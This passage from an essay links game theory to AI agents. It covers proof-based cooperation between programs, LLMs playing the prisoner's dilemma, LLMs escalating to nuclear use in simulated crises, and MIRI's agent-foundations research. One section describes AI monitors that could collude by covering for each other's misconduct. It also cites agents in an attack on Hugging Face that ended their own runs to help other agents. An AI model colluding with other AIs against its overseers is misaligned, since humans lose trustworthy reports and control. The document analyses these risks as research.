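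*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, proposed a fix. Its programs look for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do, so the wording of the code no longer matters. One of them, often called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and as long as its proof system proves only true statements, it can't be tricked into cooperating with a defector.

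It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets itself. Each copy will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to lead round in a circle. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, breaks the circle. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate:

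- If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. P is then true.
- The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code.
- By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
- Each program finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The programs of 2014 had no limit on how long they could search, so no real computer could run them. The 2016 paper proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which made it possible to write programs that a computer can run and that cooperate with many programs besides exact copies of themselves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory in a form that a computer can check line by line.

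Another repair replaces proof with simulation. The program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. If the other program is of the same kind, it may start a simulation too, but each step has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and the rest copy it, so both players get 8. A program that always defects against this one gets 10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 5.25 on average, less than the 8 it would get by cooperating.

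With three players, each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation then starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the number can grow without end.

### What can a program learn about its opponent?

All these programs need to read their opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because a company may let others put questions to its model without showing them its workings. An agent may know only that another agent comes from the same company. Reading the code would not help much anyway. Llama 2 70B, one of the models Akata and colleagues tested, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, and nobody can prove from them what it will do in a negotiation. A program would also need some assurance that its opponent will run the code it has read.

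Cooperation doesn't always require complete knowledge. Suppose each agent has a test that always passes a cooperator but passes a defector with probability m, and that it cooperates only with agents that pass. A defector then expects 10m + 5(1 − m) = 5 + 5m. This is less than the 8 it would get by cooperating if m is below 60 per cent, so a fairly poor test is enough. But if exploiting a cooperator yielded 30 instead of 10, m would have to be below 12 per cent.

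Duclaux and colleagues studied partial knowledge more generally. In their model, each program receives probabilities for which program it faces. The more a program could learn about its opponent, the more cooperation there was in equilibrium. Cooperation also increased when successful programs spread and unsuccessful ones died out.

They regard this as a danger. Developers use some AI systems to check the work of others, and two AIs that could each report the other's misconduct face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means covering for each other. It would be better for the public if such agents knew less about one another.

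Duclaux and colleagues give the example of the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, and describe this as apparently irrational for each agent. It was irrational only if the agent cared about its own run. If all the agents wanted the same result, an agent may have lost nothing it cared about by ending its run, and so faced no dilemma. The agents' code doesn't show which was the case, because no engineer wrote their aims into it. A language model's aims, if it has any, come from its training on large amounts of text and then on people's ratings of its answers.

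### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Since researchers can't read a language model's payoffs, they usually state the payoffs in the prompt and see how the model plays. Akata and colleagues did this with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The models played 1,224 ten-round matches against one another in many two-player, two-move games. GPT-4 had the best overall score. It did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, mainly because it was unforgiving.

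In one test GPT-4 faced a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 started by cooperating, switched to defection, and never cooperated again. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the first defection. But its partner got 10 instead of 82, so the pair scored 54 fewer points in total. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in every round, which is the best reply and earns 95.

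GPT-4's play looks like the strategy of permanent punishment that Nash described in 1950, but seemingly without the reasoning behind it. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, though both should matter to a selfish player.

GPT-4 did worse in a game that resembles Schelling's puzzle of heads and tails. The players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 and the second 7, and the other option reverses those scores. People who play repeatedly often alternate between the two options, which gives each player an average of 8.5. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so it got 10 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest. It could predict the program's next move correctly from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't act on the prediction unless the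 prompt asked it to predict first.

Renaming the options, changing points to dollars and adding a cover story made little difference to these habits. But when the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection, as people do when told the same thing. Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common when the prompt made GPT-4 predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, but people's scores did not differ between the two versions.

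Models from different companies play the same game differently. Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2025. Payne summarises the results, from nearly 32,000 decisions, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous among hostile opponents. Claude was more flexible. OpenAI's models were more generous than the company's earlier GPT-4, which had been unforgiving.

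*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had two models play users, developers and regulators. Repeating the game for ten rounds changed how OpenAI's GPT-4o played, while Mistral Large was less sensitive to repetition and tended to cooperate, which the paper suggests may come from its training. To predict how such an agent will play, one has to know which model it runs on as well as the payoffs.

### Simulated nuclear crises

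Payne then moved from the prisoner's dilemma to nuclear strategy, RAND's own subject. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The choices ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

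At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear action, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

Deadlines seemed to matter greatly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for many turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign near the end. Payne suggests that its training makes it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. Game theory offers a simpler explanation, that a player who is sure to lose has little reason to avoid a gamble. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for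 firm statistics and that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

The rules explain much of the violence. The side that chose the more aggressive action took territory from the other in proportion to the difference in aggressiveness. Because Payne intended territory to stand for advantage of any kind, the contest was zero-sum, and the two sides could not both win by keeping the peace. Schelling had rejected the zero-sum assumption for nuclear crises. The finding that the models lack a taboo against nuclear weapons is therefore weak, although it contrasts sharply with the restraint of the officials in Schelling's war games of 1961.

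Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a simpler problem. The model advises a country that has nuclear weapons against one that has none, in the last round of a board game, and its leaders expect it to win. In the mildest version, the country is far ahead and will win anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

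To separate the language of the question from that of the reasoning, Touchent added an instruction about which language Claude Sonnet should think in. These are its launch rates in the same scenario:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% | 37% |
| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the prompt's language. Telling it to reason in English alone raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. In Japanese the model often brought up the moral cost of a launch, which the prompt never mentioned.

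Touchent calls launching the best move in game-theoretic terms, but that is true only if winning is all that counts. In the mildest version the country wins either way, so even a small concern for the other side's people makes restraint the better choice. A model that holds back may be acting on payoffs that the prompt left out. Field raised the same problem about statesmen.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, with real countries in the leading roles. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when the country was North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased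 the rate for three models.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour differed enormously between them:

| | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| **Touchent** | Board game, opponent can't retaliate, prompt in English | Launched in all 90 runs |
| **Payne, no deadline** | Long crisis against a nuclear rival | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| **Payne, deadline** | The same, with a fixed end | Used them in every game |
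| **Jensen and colleagues** | One recommendation, five options | Recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because a good strategist would respond to differences between situations. But a strategist's choices should not depend on the language it reasons in or change when the same question is asked again. In the experiments, the models show some of the behavior that theory predicts and some human habits, such as forgiving a player who may have made a mistake. Knowing which model is playing and what the prompt contains predicts play better than either theory or human habits.

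The models used the language of strategists. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of Payne's games, and Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne thinks the models probably learned this from human writing, including the literature on strategy. Schelling's work may have been in their training data, so their use of his ideas is poor evidence that those ideas hold for AI agents in general.

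AI agents have one advantage over statesmen as a subject for theory, because theories about them are easier to test. Dalkey complained in 1964 that RAND had no good way to test its games. Jensen and colleagues collected 380,560 answers from AI models, and anyone can repeat their work. A theory of how a particular model bargains can therefore be proved wrong quickly and publicly, but companies keep replacing the models that such theories describe.

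### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI made the most sustained attempt to build a formal theory for AI agents, and its programme resembles RAND's early work on games. At both, a small group of mathematicians worked on foundations because they expected a new kind of danger that existing theory couldn't handle. MIRI's stated aim is to reduce the risk that advanced AI will wipe out humanity. From 2013 it concentrated on what it called *agent foundations*, the study of how an ideal reasoning agent would make decisions and form beliefs. MIRI hoped that people who understood such agents mathematically could build one that did what they intended.

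Functional decision theory and the proofs of cooperation between programs were among the main results. In 2016 MIRI's researchers also published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. This matters for decision theory because an agent that reasons about its own function has to be uncertain about what the function will output. Two of the researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, later wrote about agents that are part of the world they reason about, unlike the players in a game, who are outside the payoff table.

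From 2017 to 2020 MIRI moved most of its effort to more practical engineering research. Afterwards its research leaders judged that none of the approaches its staff were pursuing was promising enough to concentrate on. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its first priority. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism that anyone would solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims in time, and to relatively more hope for other approaches. Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the change had eliminated the agent foundations team and his job. *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* describes the case for the new strategy as simpler and less technical than the old one. In brief, MIRI argues that people shouldn't build superintelligence now because it would probably cause a catastrophe.

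None of these accounts calls the mathematics wrong. MIRI cited a lack of time, whereas Flood and Dalkey had blamed the difficulty of the problems.

In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion defended the team as "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider field of AI. There is some support for this. Duclaux and colleagues, most of whom work in Zürich, built directly on the 2014 proofs and study a problem that developers face now. But influencing discussions is a modest achievement for a programme meant to make AI safe. Duclaux and colleagues ran their experiments on small programs in a simulated prisoner's dilemma, and companies don't yet build agents that look for proofs about one another.

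The comparison with RAND has limits. RAND had a customer that needed to buy bombers and choose bases, and when game theory didn't help, many of the same people could work on systems analysis instead. MIRI depended on donors, and no AI developer was waiting for its results. RAND's strategists wanted advice against an existing enemy whose payoffs they could only guess, while MIRI asked how people should design an agent that didn't exist yet. In that respect, MIRI's work was more like designing the spectrum auctions, where the theorists could choose the rules.

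Fifty years passed between von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and the first spectrum auction. Agent foundations is much younger, so it could still prove useful even though it has had little practical use so far. MIRI stopped prioritizing the field because it didn't expect to have that long. Meanwhile, companies have built their agents by training them, whereas a theory of the best decision rule would help most if developers wrote the rule themselves.
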